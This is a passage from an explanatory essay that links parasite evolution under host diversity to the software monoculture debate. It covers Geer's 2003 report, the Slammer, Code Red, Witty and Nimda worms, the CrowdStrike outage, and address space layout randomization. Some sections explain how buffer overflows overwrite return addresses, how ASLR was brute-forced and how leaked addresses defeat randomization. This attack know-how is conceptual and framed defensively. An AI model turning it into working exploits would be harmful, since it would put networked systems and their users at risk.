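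The result also helps explain why planting a small amount of a resistant variety is risky. If plants with one resistance gene make up an intermediate share of a crop, parasites on the susceptible plants produce mutants, and mutants that can infect the resistant plants gain an advantage. If the resistant share stays the same size but includes a second or third resistance gene, each mutation gives the parasite less advantage.

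### Generalist parasites

*Host diversity slows bacteriophage adaptation* (2021) reports that a phage could adapt to any of several new hosts, but did so more slowly when there were more of them. The phages came from cultures with one host they could already infect and up to three strains of *E. coli*. According to *When is it better to be a jack of all trades*, an account of the same experiment, phages from the more varied cultures were more likely to infect several hosts, but these generalists tended to be worse at infecting each host than a specialist would have been.

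A mosquito parasite showed a similar pattern. In *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, Legros and Koella (2010) let the parasite evolve for 13 generations on one of four mosquito lines, on all four together, or on the four in turn. Parasites kept on one line became most infective on that line and least infective on the others. Those exposed to all four had intermediate success on every line.

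Diversity may therefore replace a parasite that devastates one type of host with one that moderately harms every type. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much infectivity the generalist loses. The loss can be small, as with the anti-CRISPR phage, which a single gene allowed to attack every clone.

### Spreading resistance or stacking it

A plant breeder with two resistance genes can put them in different plants, which biologists call mixing, or put both in every plant, which they call pyramiding. *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* (Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues, 2024) compared these two strategies and a compromise called combining, in which some resistant hosts carry one gene and the rest carry both. The share of resistant hosts was the same in all three.

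In a hypothetical population, 90 percent of hosts are resistant, $R_0 = 2.5$, and the parasite acquires each escape mutation with probability $\mu = 2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ every time it replicates. The two resistances are A and B.

| Deployment | Resistant hosts | Mutations needed before the parasite can spread | Probability per replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Half carry A, half carry B | One, against A or B | $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
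| Combining | Half carry A, half carry A and B | One, against A | $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Pyramiding | All carry A and B | Two, against A and B | $7.8 \times 10^{-14}$ |

Under mixing, a parasite that escapes A can infect 55 percent of hosts and begins to spread. As its descendants multiply, one of them may acquire the mutation against B. Under pyramiding, a parasite that escapes only A can still infect only the susceptible 10 percent, so it gains nothing. It needs both mutations at once, or one soon after the other, before its descendants die out. If we ignore that second, narrow route, the parasite is about 7 million times as likely to make the necessary change in one replication under mixing as under pyramiding.

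For a parasite that would die out without evolving, the approximate chances of escape in the model are

$$P_{\text{mixing}} \approx 2V\mu s, \qquad P_{\text{combining}} \approx V\mu s,$$

where $V$ is the number of parasites introduced and

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0(1-c)(1-f_R/2)}$$

is the chance that a mutant with one escape mutation avoids dying out. Here $c$ is the fraction by which the mutation slows reproduction. Mixing has the factor of 2 because either mutation will do. Under pyramiding, the chance has no term in $\mu$ and begins with $\mu^2$, which is far smaller.

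Gandon and colleagues tested the prediction by adding different doses of phage to *S. thermophilus*, with 96 cultures for each dose and arrangement. As in the example, 90 percent of the bacteria were resistant. After 22 hours, the phage had overcome at least one resistance most often under mixing and least often under pyramiding. It did so less often under combining than under mixing when the single-resistance bacteria carried spacer B. When they carried spacer A, the difference was not significant, probably because the phage could overcome that resistance more easily.

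More surprisingly, phages that could overcome both spacers also appeared most often under mixing, where no bacterium carried both. Hosts with only one spacer had let the phage acquire the two mutations one at a time. Broniewski, Meaden and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of phage genetic diversity on bacterial resistance evolution*, also found evidence that stacking is hard to overcome. They bred unusually diverse phage populations, which were 10 to 200 times better than uniform ones at infecting bacteria with one spacer, but none of the phages could infect any of the six clones with two.

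Earlier models sometimes favored mixing. Gandon and colleagues explain that those models left out changes in population size and the extinction of rare mutants by chance. The models also compared strategies by their long-run results, and mixing can keep parasites with several escape mutations from taking over. A grower who wants to prevent an outbreak has more reason to pyramid, and a review of crop studies that Gandon and colleagues cite found pyramiding the most durable strategy. Work on broccoli with insect-killing toxins suggests that plants with two toxins may lose their advantage if farmers also grow plants with only one, because the insects can adapt to the toxins one at a time.

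Stacking resistances has the greatest advantage over spreading them when few are available. By the earlier figures, spreading eight resistances across the same population would also leave a single-escape mutant unable to sustain itself. The model also leaves out some weaknesses of stacking. Two parasites in the same host might exchange genes and combine their escape mutations. A single large change, such as gaining an anti-CRISPR gene, might defeat all the stacked resistances at once.

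### Blind mutation and planned attacks

Host diversity slows the adaptation of a parasite that mutates at random, provided that each escape mutation lets the parasite infect only a small part of the host population and no single change defeats every resistance. The best evidence comes from bacteria and phages, where infection is highly specific. The size of the effect is less certain in crops and animals, whose parasites often overcome resistance gradually.

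In the 2004 debate on operating systems, Geer faced Scott Charney of Microsoft. By Geer's account, Charney had argued that computer attacks differ fundamentally from biological evolution because a virus writer thinks about the target, while mutations are random and have no goal. Geer replied that evolution needs only selection, whatever the source of the variation, and that an intelligent opponent therefore serves "merely to compress time."

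The speed at which a parasite evolves can alone change whether host diversity stops it. Chabas, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems*, modeled bacteria that acquire spacers at random during an outbreak. If the phage could not mutate, it always died out once bacteria had about a one in a million chance of acquiring a spacer at each infection. At realistic mutation rates, the phage always survived until that chance reached roughly 10 to 50 in a million. To stop a phage that could mutate, the bacteria had to acquire spacers at least ten times as readily, which made them more diverse.

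Stacking defenses also helps less when attackers adapt faster. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of defeating each of two defenses. An attempt then has a 19 percent chance of defeating at least one of them if they are spread across different machines, but a 1 percent chance of defeating both if they are stacked on every machine. The advantage of stacking falls here from a factor of millions to a factor of 19.

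Foresight makes a larger difference, and Geer's reply does not account for it. Under pyramiding, a parasite with only one of the two mutations it needs has no advantage, so natural selection does not preserve that mutation while the second arises. A person can work out how to defeat the first defense, keep the method, and then start on the second. The person's total is therefore the sum of the attempts each defense takes, whereas for blind mutation it is in effect the product. At one chance in ten per attempt, the person needs an average of 20 attempts, compared with 100 if both methods have to succeed by luck at the same time. At the phage's mutation rate, the corresponding figures are about 7 million and 13 trillion.

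This advantage depends on being able to practice on each defense separately, which an attacker who can buy the same software can usually do in private. An attacker who cannot tell which defense stopped a failed attack is closer to the phage's position.

Planning also makes it easier to be a generalist. An escape mutation may slow a parasite's reproduction, and these effects accumulate. An extra exploit makes a worm somewhat larger and more complicated, but it need not weaken the worm's other exploits. An attacker can also look deliberately for a component that all the variants share. Anti-CRISPR genes, which target such a component, evolved without any planning, but a person who has read the design documents may find one sooner.

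On the other hand, human attackers have limited time and can choose another target if an attack is not worth the trouble, whereas a phage goes on replicating whatever the odds. Geer expected a more diverse computing environment to demand more skill from attackers and so reduce their number, an effect with no real counterpart in the phage experiments. This deterrent is likely to be strongest against amateurs with one borrowed exploit, and weakest against a well-funded group that wants a particular target and can afford to study every variant it runs.

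## The Microsoft monoculture debate from 2003 on

On September 24, 2003, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report that used the monoculture argument to advise governments. The CCIA was a trade group that had warned about Microsoft's power during the antitrust case of the 1990s. The report argued that reliance on Windows had become a danger to national infrastructure. It cited one estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the client software sold to American consumers in 2002, and another that put its market share above 97 percent. The CCIA said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

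### The case against Windows

Geer and colleagues thought two kinds of attack could harm a whole society. One is an attack on a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. Governments know where these targets are and can concentrate their defenses there. The other is an attack that cascades, with each infected computer attacking others. The report's examples were the worms Nimda (2001) and Slammer (January 2003), which Geer and colleagues said spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. They thought the greatest danger lay among ordinary users, whose computers were gaining power much faster than the users were gaining skill.

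Keeping spares, the usual protection against breakdowns, works well when breakdowns are random. It adds almost no protection against a worm, because a worm that can infect a server can also infect an identical spare. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a different kind of system could protect against a cascade.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) blamed lock-in for customers' failure to diversify on their own. Microsoft tied its applications to Windows through undocumented interfaces that it could change at will, so competitors could not easily replace one part of the package. People who exchanged Office documents with colleagues had to keep using Office, and for many organizations Office was the only reason to stay with Microsoft.

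The report treated complexity, which causes flaws, as a separate problem from monoculture. Complexity adds flaws to a program regardless of how many computers run it, and even a simple program with one flaw is a monoculture risk if nearly all computers run it. Geer and colleagues connected the two problems by arguing that Microsoft's tight integration, which helped lock in customers, also merged small modules into large ones that nobody fully understood.

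The weakest part of the report is its estimate of complexity. It used a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Microsoft's operating systems reportedly had four to six times as much code as their competitors, so the report estimated that they had 15 to 35 times the complexity and, by default, 15 to 35 times as many flaws. It offered no count of flaws to support this. Olavsrud (2003), in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, quoted the analyst Michael Gartenberg, who pointed out that 16 of the previous year's 29 advisories from CERT, a center that tracks vulnerabilities, involved Linux or other open-source products. Advisories are a crude measure too, but that figure is hard to reconcile with such a large difference.

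The report had better evidence on patching. Microsoft had issued 39 patches in 2003 by mid-September, about one every six days. Many home users did not understand the patches, and operators of critical systems were afraid to install them without testing, so known flaws accumulated. The Slammer worm exploited a flaw that had had a patch for six months.

Geer and colleagues opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company because that would create two monopolies. They wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer equally good versions of Office for other systems. They also proposed capping any operating system at 50 percent of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

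The report claimed that this cap "would moot monoculture risk," which is too strong, because with two equally common systems a worm could still infect all the computers running one of them. The proposal also didn't specify whether the variety should be within firms or across them. An industry could comply by having half its firms use only Windows and the other half only Linux. An attack that stopped every Windows firm would then leave the Linux firms running, but each firm would be as exposed as before. Requiring every firm to run both systems would protect individual firms better but cost more.

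By the day after publication, Geer had lost his job as chief technology officer of @Stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft. @Stake said it had not approved the report and that the report's values and opinions were not in line with its own. Geer said the report had cost him his job, but Fisher (2004) noted in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* that both companies denied Microsoft had played any part.

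### Objections and replies

At a USENIX conference in Boston in June 2004, Geer and Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief trustworthy computing strategist, took opposite sides on whether an operating system monoculture threatens security (Geer and Charney, *Debate*, 2004).

Charney argued that an even split between Windows and Linux would not help much. According to an audience member's notes, *Debate* (chd, 2004), he said that an attacker could write one attack with a branch for each system or launch two attacks at once. The 1988 Internet worm had already done something similar. But hitting both systems requires having a working exploit for each at the same time, and on the earlier assumptions the chance of that is 1 percent instead of 10. A patient attacker can improve these odds by saving an exploit for one system until an exploit for the other turns up, so diversity offers less protection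 against attackers who can keep their exploits secret.

Charney also said, like Marcus Ranum, that Windows machines already varied more than most people thought. Firewalls and patches reduce how many machines an exploit can reach, but Slammer still infected tens of thousands of vulnerable machines six months after the patch was released. At the debate, Ranum asked why Geer had singled out Microsoft rather than, say, Intel's instruction set or the dominant browser. Geer replied that the data supported his choice. Ranum's question was reasonable because the argument applies to any widely shared component, and Geer himself had told Olavsrud's publication that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad."

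Charney's best evidence was Slammer, which caused widespread disruption by infecting less than 0.2 percent of the machines on the Internet. He argued that if so few machines could do so much damage, diversity would require millions of operating systems. In fact, just over 500 equally common variants would be enough to keep each one's share below 0.2 percent, though nobody could maintain that many separately written operating systems either. Geer suggested using spare computing power to give every machine its own instruction set, which would create variation automatically, without anyone having to write each system separately.

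Diverse machines still share a network. A Google employee at the debate said his company ran several platforms, but that a single remote attack based on Windows could swamp its Unix servers and use up their bandwidth. Geer suggested limiting bandwidth, which addresses that problem more directly than changing operating systems.

The computer scientist Ed Felten was in the audience and raised his hand for both sides, before and after the debate. In CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, a post on the site of a Princeton technology policy center, he agreed with Geer that monoculture was dangerous and with Charney that its critics had no convincing remedy. He thought real competition would probably produce enough diversity, since users have a reason to switch to less common products that attract fewer attacks. But users have little reason to consider the risk their choices create for everyone else, a point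 made earlier on Felten's blog. A competitive market might therefore produce less diversity than is best for society.

A commenter on Felten's post imagined a market divided equally among Windows, Macintosh and Linux. If a worm could disable the Internet by capturing any one of them, the commenter argued, attackers would have three times as many ways to succeed. On the earlier assumptions, the risk of at least one successful attack rises from 10 percent to 27 percent. Someone replied on the blog that this was true of attacks that flood the network, but that diversity would help against attacks that wipe hard disks. On the same assumptions, the chance that all three systems lose their disks is only 0.1 percent. The commenter's figure depends on each system remaining as easy to attack as Windows was alone. If attackers had to divide a fixed amount of effort among the three, the risk would rise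 less.

The other common objection was cost. Charney cited Southwest Airlines, which flew one type of plane so that any pilot could fly any aircraft and maintenance stayed simple, accepting the risk that regulators might ground its whole fleet. Gartenberg warned that a business with several operating systems has to pay for the security problems of all of them. He favored diversity only where another system did a particular job better. eWeek's *Theres More than One Monoculture* added that a deliberately more complicated environment would probably make human carelessness worse.

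An airline can reasonably accept the risk to its own fleet. The case for government action is stronger when the people who would suffer from a shared failure have no say in the choice, as when every hospital in a region buys the same system.

A monoculture could also be safe if its common product were sound, an argument Udell quoted from The Register, a technology news site, in *Monoculture on the Potomac*. Udell hoped that competition between open-source developers and Microsoft would make both write better software. Better software reduces the chance of an attack, but it can still have unknown flaws, which every system in a monoculture would share.

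### How much time diversity buys

A worm that chooses its targets at random spreads more slowly when fewer machines have the flaw. Suppose each infected machine sends $r$ probes a second to random Internet addresses, of which there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. If $N$ machines are vulnerable, each probe has a chance of $N/2^{32}$ of reaching one. While infections are still rare, their number grows at the rate

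$$K = \frac{rN}{2^{32}}$$

and doubles every

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{K} = \frac{2^{32}\ln 2}{rN}$$

seconds. Halving $N$ therefore doubles the doubling time.

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) found this effect in data on Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in 2001. In July each infected server initially compromised about 1.8 others an hour. When the worm became active again on August 1, the rate was only about 0.7. The worm's code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to less than 40 percent of its earlier level. At these rates, the time it took for the number of infected servers to double rose from 23 minutes to 59. Patching had caused the reduction, but replacing some of the servers with a different product would have slowed the worm in the same way.

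Slammer was much faster. It attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and a related desktop product, and it could infect a machine with a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine did not wait for replies, so it could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that each infected machine sent an average of 4,000 probes a second during the worm's early growth, and that at least 75,000 machines were infected in all.

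With these figures, the formula gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported a measured time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. A total of about 88,000 vulnerable machines would account for the small difference.

The table shows how Slammer would have spread if fewer machines had been vulnerable. The calculations are based on the measured doubling time and assume one infected machine at the start and no congestion.

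| Vulnerable machines | Equal variants | Doubling time | Time to infect 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 1 | 8.5 seconds | 2.7 minutes |
| 37,500 | 2 | 17 seconds | 5.2 minutes |
| 18,750 | 4 | 34 seconds | 9.8 minutes |
| 7,500 | 10 | 85 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 750 | 100 | 14 minutes | 3 hours |

In the simple model, halving the population of vulnerable machines would have delayed Slammer by about two and a half minutes. The worm actually took up to ten minutes to infect 90 percent of them, because after about three minutes its own traffic had clogged many networks. Even if halving the population had doubled the real time, administrators would have gained only ten more minutes. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had long since infected nearly every machine it could. In the simple model, giving administrators a full hour would have required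 splitting the machines equally among about 30 software variants.

The same reduction would have helped far more against Code Red. Moore and colleagues put its infections at 359,000 servers. If that was the number of vulnerable servers, halving it would have increased the time to infect 90 percent of them from about 8 hours to 16, which is enough time for people to identify a worm and start blocking it.

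Slammer is a poor example for the 2003 report's argument, although diversity would still have limited how many machines it could infect. The worm did spread by cascade, as Geer and colleagues said, but it exploited a flaw in a product on a tiny share of computers rather than in software that nearly all of them ran. A 50 percent cap on operating systems would not have prevented a worm with so few victims.

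### Small populations and worms with several exploits

Moore and colleagues warned in 2003 that rare software was no longer safe. Attackers had mostly ignored programs on fewer than about 20,000 machines, because random probes seldom found a machine running them. They estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

The Witty worm confirmed the warning about monoculture on March 19, 2004. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable. These computers ran firewall products from Internet Security Systems, a much smaller company than Microsoft, and their owners had taken more care over security than most. The worm appeared one day after the company disclosed the flaw and released a patch. It reached most of the vulnerable machines in about 45 minutes and gradually destroyed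 data on their hard disks.

Shannon and Moore saw 110 machines infected with Witty in the first 10 seconds and 160 after 30 seconds, which meant that the attacker had either prepared a list of targets or already controlled some of them. At the peak, the average infected machine sent 970 packets a second. In the growth model, a worm with that rate and 160 initial infections reaches 90 percent of the population in 40 minutes, close to what happened. From a single machine it would have needed about 71 minutes, so preparation saved the attacker roughly half an hour.

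Nicholas Weaver, who had also studied Slammer, told eWeek that the Witty worm could have spread as quickly as Slammer if it had targeted a more common platform. A product's popularity therefore affects both how fast a worm spreads and how much total damage it does. The small number of vulnerable machines protected the rest of the Internet by limiting how many disks Witty could damage, but its victims gained little from having chosen an uncommon product.

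Nimda, which appeared on September 18, 2001, showed how an attacker can combine methods. Staniford and colleagues list five ways in which it is thought to have spread:

- It attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server.
- It e-mailed itself as an attachment to addresses it found on infected machines.
- It copied itself to folders that other computers on the network could open.
- It added code to web pages to infect people who visited them.
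- It looked for back doors that two earlier worms had left behind.

The 2003 report described Nimda's five ways of spreading as separate vulnerabilities, but that overstates how many flaws in Microsoft's code the worm needed. Open folders are a matter of configuration, and the back doors came from other attackers, so a different operating system would not necessarily have removed those routes. Many firewalls let e-mail through, so Nimda could enter an organization as an attachment and then spread inside it by other methods. At the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, its probes rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour.

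Nimda used several methods to infect the same family of products, so it is not evidence that attackers could easily cross between operating systems. But anyone calculating a population's exposure to such a worm has to count every machine that at least one of its methods can reach.

### Thresholds and Geer's choice of 2005

At the debate, Geer said that the risk of a systemwide failure rises sharply when one system exceeds 50 percent of the population, "or possibly, 43%." The lower figure came from Gorman's simulation. When Geer repeated it in his 2005 column, he left out the simulation's assumptions about how machines connect, how fast the worm spreads and how soon machines recover. The threshold has limited application, since the Slammer and Witty worms attacked products that ran on far fewer than 43 percent of all computers. If the threshold did apply, the 50 percent cap would be too high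 to keep a system below it.

In the same column, Geer said organizations could either embrace monoculture, because risk is easier to manage consistently when all machines are alike, or avoid it so that something would survive. He observed that security specialists had already diversified their own equipment. At their conferences, about 30 percent of laptops were Macs and 35 percent ran Linux, which leaves about 35 percent for Windows. He saw almost no chance of a cascade in such a group.

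Geer assumed that any infection that got inside a firm would spread to all its computers. A firm with 5,000 computers would therefore have an even chance of total infection if each computer had about a 1 in 7,200 chance of letting the infection in. For a firm with 100,000 computers, a chance of about 1 in 144,000 per computer would be enough. Geer then supposed that every employee visited one random website out of 25 million. About 3,400 infected sites would give the smaller firm an even chance of total infection, and about 175 would do the same for the larger one.

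Diversity would help here if it stopped an infection from spreading through the whole firm. Suppose the 5,000 machines are split equally between two systems, each machine still has a risk of 1 in 7,200, and no infection can cross from one system to the other. Each half has a 29 percent chance of going down. The chance of losing the whole firm falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, while the chance of losing at least one half remains 50 percent. That chance rose in the earlier examples, but it does not rise here because Geer assigned the risk to each machine and not to each variant. Dividing the internal network into sealed sections could have much the same effect without a second operating system.

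In the column, Geer mistakenly estimated that attackers already controlled 15 percent of desktops. He assumed 30,000 newly captured machines a day for 100 days, out of 200 million computers, which gives 1.5 percent. Readers discussed the possible missing decimal point in the comments on Schneier (2005), *Monocultures and Operating Systems*.

Geer conceded that the 2003 report had not caused a rush to diversify. Ten days after it was published, members of Congress questioned the Department of Homeland Security's chief information officer about monoculture, but the department still ended up with more than 200,000 desktops, all running Microsoft software. The National Science Foundation did give Stephanie Forrest and Mike Reiter $750,000 to study the subject. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), the savings from standardization still outweighed security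 concerns three years after the report. By then Microsoft had announced that Windows Vista would randomize the placement of its code, so that copies of the same system would differ.

In *Software Monoculture* (2010), Schneier argued for concentrating on protecting existing systems. A lobster lays thousands of eggs and ignores them, while a bird lays a few and works hard to keep most of the young alive, and he thought computer infrastructure was more like the bird. The comparison suits a company that cannot tolerate losing half its computers, even if the other half survives. But a company can combine careful protection with diversity, and one that depends on a single system still needs a plan in case that system fails.

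### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, computers running the same software failed together without being attacked. The security company CrowdStrike had sent an update to Falcon, its program for detecting intrusions. The new detection rules used 21 pieces of data, but the program on each Windows computer supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside its list and crashed. Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

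Microsoft estimated that the update had crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Only Windows machines running Falcon were vulnerable; Macs and Linux computers running it kept working. This group was much smaller than the Windows population, but it included many computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, where a shared failure does unusual harm. As with Slammer, failures in a small share of the world's machines caused widespread disruption.

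CrowdStrike's update reached computers directly and did not spread between them, so diversity could only limit how many failed. Organizations kept some computers working if they had Macs or used a different security product on some Windows machines. A reader of Schneier's 2010 essay had described a similar earlier case, in which a faulty McAfee antivirus update disabled his organization's Windows machines and a few Linux and Mac computers kept it running.

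A company can get some of the same protection by installing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a randomly chosen 1 percent of its customers' computers and waited, only about 85,000 would have crashed. This is cheaper than maintaining two products, but it leaves the remaining machines without the update for longer. The Witty worm arrived a day after the patch for the flaw it exploited, so stages that take hours are much safer than stages that take weeks. Staging doesn't protect against a flaw that is already on every machine.

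### Concentration and policy in 2025 and 2026

Windows is less dominant than it was in 2003. StatCounter, which measures visits to websites, put Windows' share of desktop computers at roughly 70 percent in 2025. This figure is not directly comparable with the older ones, but it is well above the proposed 50 percent cap. Microsoft responded to the CrowdStrike failure by working with security companies on ways to run their products outside the Windows kernel, and it began offering them an early version in 2025. A faulty update to a security product that runs outside the kernel should be less likely to crash the whole computer, even if every computer receives it.

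Much of the concentration has moved to cloud services, where many organizations rent computing from the same few companies. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took more than 60 percent of spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025. Even if customers of one provider run different operating systems, their systems can still fail together if the provider's network or login service breaks down.

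Policymakers have mostly asked organizations to manage their dependence on suppliers and have not limited any product's share. The US government's catalogue of security controls, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes one called "Heterogeneity," which recommends using diverse technologies, but none of the catalogue's standard baselines requires it.

The European Union has gone further in finance with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Before a bank or insurer buys technology services for a critical function, it must consider whether the contract would make it too dependent on a supplier it could not easily replace. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 technology providers as critical to the financial sector, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, so 2026 is the first full year of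 direct oversight of these companies. The act does not cap any provider's share of the market, so each bank can assess its own contract carefully and still choose the same provider as most of its competitors.

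## Making copies of one program differ at random

After the Slammer worm disrupted Continental Airlines in 2003, the company considered running more than one kind of system so that some of its computers would survive the next worm. Its director of information security, Andre Gold, told eWeek that the decision depended on money, because each system would have needed its own specialist staff. Artificial diversity avoids most of that cost because developers write and maintain only one program. An automatic process changes details of each copy at random, so an exploit built for one copy may fail on another.

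### What can vary and what has to stay the same

In *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, Cohen (1993) argued that attacks succeed partly because attackers keep changing their methods while defenses stay the same. He proposed automatically generating many equivalent versions of a program, meaning versions that always produce the same sequence of outputs from the same sequence of inputs. The versions can therefore differ in speed, size and the instructions they use. For example, a program can double a number by multiplying it by two or by adding it to itself. Cohen's other methods included reordering instructions, adding instructions that do nothing, and storing the program in an encoded form that the computer decodes as it runs.

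The rules of a programming language fix what a program must do, but they leave many details open, such as where in memory a variable goes. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, usually settle these details the same way every time. Forrest and colleagues wanted compilers to settle them at random. They expected changes to require the fewest resources if the computer made them as it loaded the program. They also suggested giving each computer its own names for the services that programs request from the operating system, so that a program from elsewhere would not run until someone converted it to use those names.

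Researchers tested this kind of random variation by modifying a compiler to add between 8 and 64 bytes, in steps of 8, to the larger blocks of a program's temporary memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program. The padding did not noticeably change the speed of two other programs, although it increased temporary memory use by an estimated 10 to 15 percent. But each block had only eight possible amounts of padding, so an attacker guessing the amount for one block would be right one time in eight.

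### Moving a program around in memory

The attack on the printing program was a buffer overflow, which is possible when a program stores input in a fixed space, called a buffer, without checking that the input fits. Input that is too long overwrites the memory next to the buffer. That memory may include a return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker who replaces the return address can choose what the processor runs next.

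To do this, the attacker has to know the distance from the start of the buffer to the return address and the memory address of the code to run. Attackers used to send their own code as part of the input. Operating systems then began to block code from running in writable memory, so attackers turned to code already in memory, especially the standard library that almost every program loads. Without randomization, a library function is at the same address on every identical system. Shmatikov points out in the lecture slides *Address Space Layout Randomization* that Slammer used the same code on every server it infected.

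With address space layout randomization (ASLR), the operating system shifts each main area of a program's memory by a random distance when the program starts, so that addresses differ between copies. PaX, an early version for Linux, separately shifted the program's own code, the area holding its libraries and much of its data, and the stack, where functions keep temporary data and return addresses. The operating system adjusts the program's references to match, so the program works as before. An attacker who uses an out-of-date address sends the processor to the wrong place, and the program usually crashes.

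### How many guesses it takes

With $n$ random bits, there are $2^n$ equally likely positions. An attacker who never repeats a guess is as likely to succeed on any one attempt as on any other, so the average number of attempts is

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{t=1}^{2^n} t = \frac{2^n+1}{2} \approx 2^{n-1}.$$

For 16 bits, that is 32,768 attempts. For 28 bits, it is about 134 million, or 4,096 times as many.

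Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* that 16 bits of randomness gave little protection. They added a buffer overflow, similar to one found in an Oracle product, to the Apache web server running on 32-bit Linux with PaX. Each wrong guess at a library's position in memory crashed one of Apache's worker processes and closed the connection. Apache then started a new worker with the same layout, so the researchers could rule out that position and try the next. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed where the whole library was. In ten trials, they took control of the server in an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810.

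If 216 seconds is the time needed for 32,768 guesses, other amounts of randomness would hold up the same attack for roughly these times:

| Random bits | Average number of guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 0.8 seconds |
| 16 | 32,768 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | 58 minutes |
| 28 | 134 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 115 years |

Shacham and colleagues called an attack on 28 bits of randomness infeasible. At about 150 crashes a second, it is infeasible only if somebody notices the crashes within ten days, as most administrators would.

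A contributor to Dailydave, a security mailing list, objected that the test conditions were unrealistically favorable. The two machines were on a local network, Apache allowed 150 connections at once, and a quirk of its memory meant the researchers did not have to guess another 24 bits. The network speed matters least, since even a hundredfold delay would raise the average time only to six hours. The quirk matters more. PaX shifted the stack by its own 24 random bits, and an attacker who had to guess that shift and the library's together would have had 40 bits to guess. Shacham and colleagues avoided this by using an address that Apache had left on the stack. An exploit without such a shortcut would have been much slower, but the test did show that defenders cannot count random bits toward a program's protection when an attacker may not need to guess them.

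As in the earlier guessing example, rearranging memory after every failed guess only doubles the average number of guesses needed, to 65,536, which has the same effect as adding one random bit.

Defenders can also watch for crashes, but Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would work. If the server shuts down after a crash, anyone who can crash it can keep it offline. If it shuts down only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute. Blocking the source of the guesses fails against an attacker who controls enough computers to send each guess from a different one. These objections are strong when the attacker must guess 16 bits, because nine guesses a minute would succeed in two and a half days on average. With 28 bits, guessing at the same rate would take 28 years on average.

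Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines this kind of randomization only slowed worms a little. If a worm spread like Slammer but needed 216 seconds to break into each machine, its doubling time would rise from 8.5 seconds to about 70, provided it could attack many machines at once while searching for others. Splitting the machines among eight software variants would slow Slammer by about the same amount.

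### Why 64-bit machines are harder to guess

A 32-bit address has little room for randomness. Twelve of its bits are not randomized because they give a position within a page, the smallest block of memory that the operating system moves around. PaX also did not randomize the top four bits, so that large blocks of memory would remain available. That left 16 random bits. Randomizing the top four as well would have added less than an hour to the attack.

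Shacham and colleagues expected a 64-bit machine to have at least 40 bits available for randomizing addresses, enough to rule out guessing over a network. But Linux has commonly used only 28 for libraries on 64-bit PCs, so crash monitoring still matters there. A 32-bit program running on a 64-bit machine gets no benefit from the longer addresses.

### What a leaked address gives away

If an attacker can make the program reveal an address, they do not have to guess the others in the same area of memory. ASLR shifts everything in an area by the same distance, so the gaps between functions stay the same. If one library function always comes 5,000 bytes after another, an attacker who learns the address of the earlier function can add 5,000 to find the later one, and can find the rest of the library in the same way. One leaked address is enough, whether the system uses 16 random bits or 40.

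The flaw that leaks the address is usually in code that all the copies share. An attacker can therefore write one exploit that obtains each machine's layout and uses it to attack that machine. The differences between copies then no longer limit how many machines the exploit can reach. The anti-CRISPR gene had much the same effect on bacteria, whose spacers differed but relied on the same machinery. ASLR still forces the attacker to find two flaws, or one that can both leak the address and enable the attack, and fixing either flaw can stop it.

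Shuffling smaller pieces of a program forces an attacker to learn more addresses, but a program that leaks one address can often leak many. *SoK*, the 2014 survey of automated diversity, describes an attack that used JavaScript in a web page to read the browser's code from memory and assemble an exploit to fit it. Another attack needed no direct leak and gradually located useful code in a web server by checking whether each attempt crashed the server.

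*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, proposed running two or more automatically varied copies of a program on the same input and watching for differences in their behavior. This design does not depend on secrets. If the copies use separate ranges of addresses, an address that works in one is invalid in the other, so an attack that depends on it makes the copies behave differently even if the attacker knows both layouts. The system must run everything at least twice. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity*, by Davis, Larsen and colleagues (2018), found that some combinations of methods of varying programs are open to attack in such a system even though each method is safe alone.

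### Randomizing instructions and compiled code

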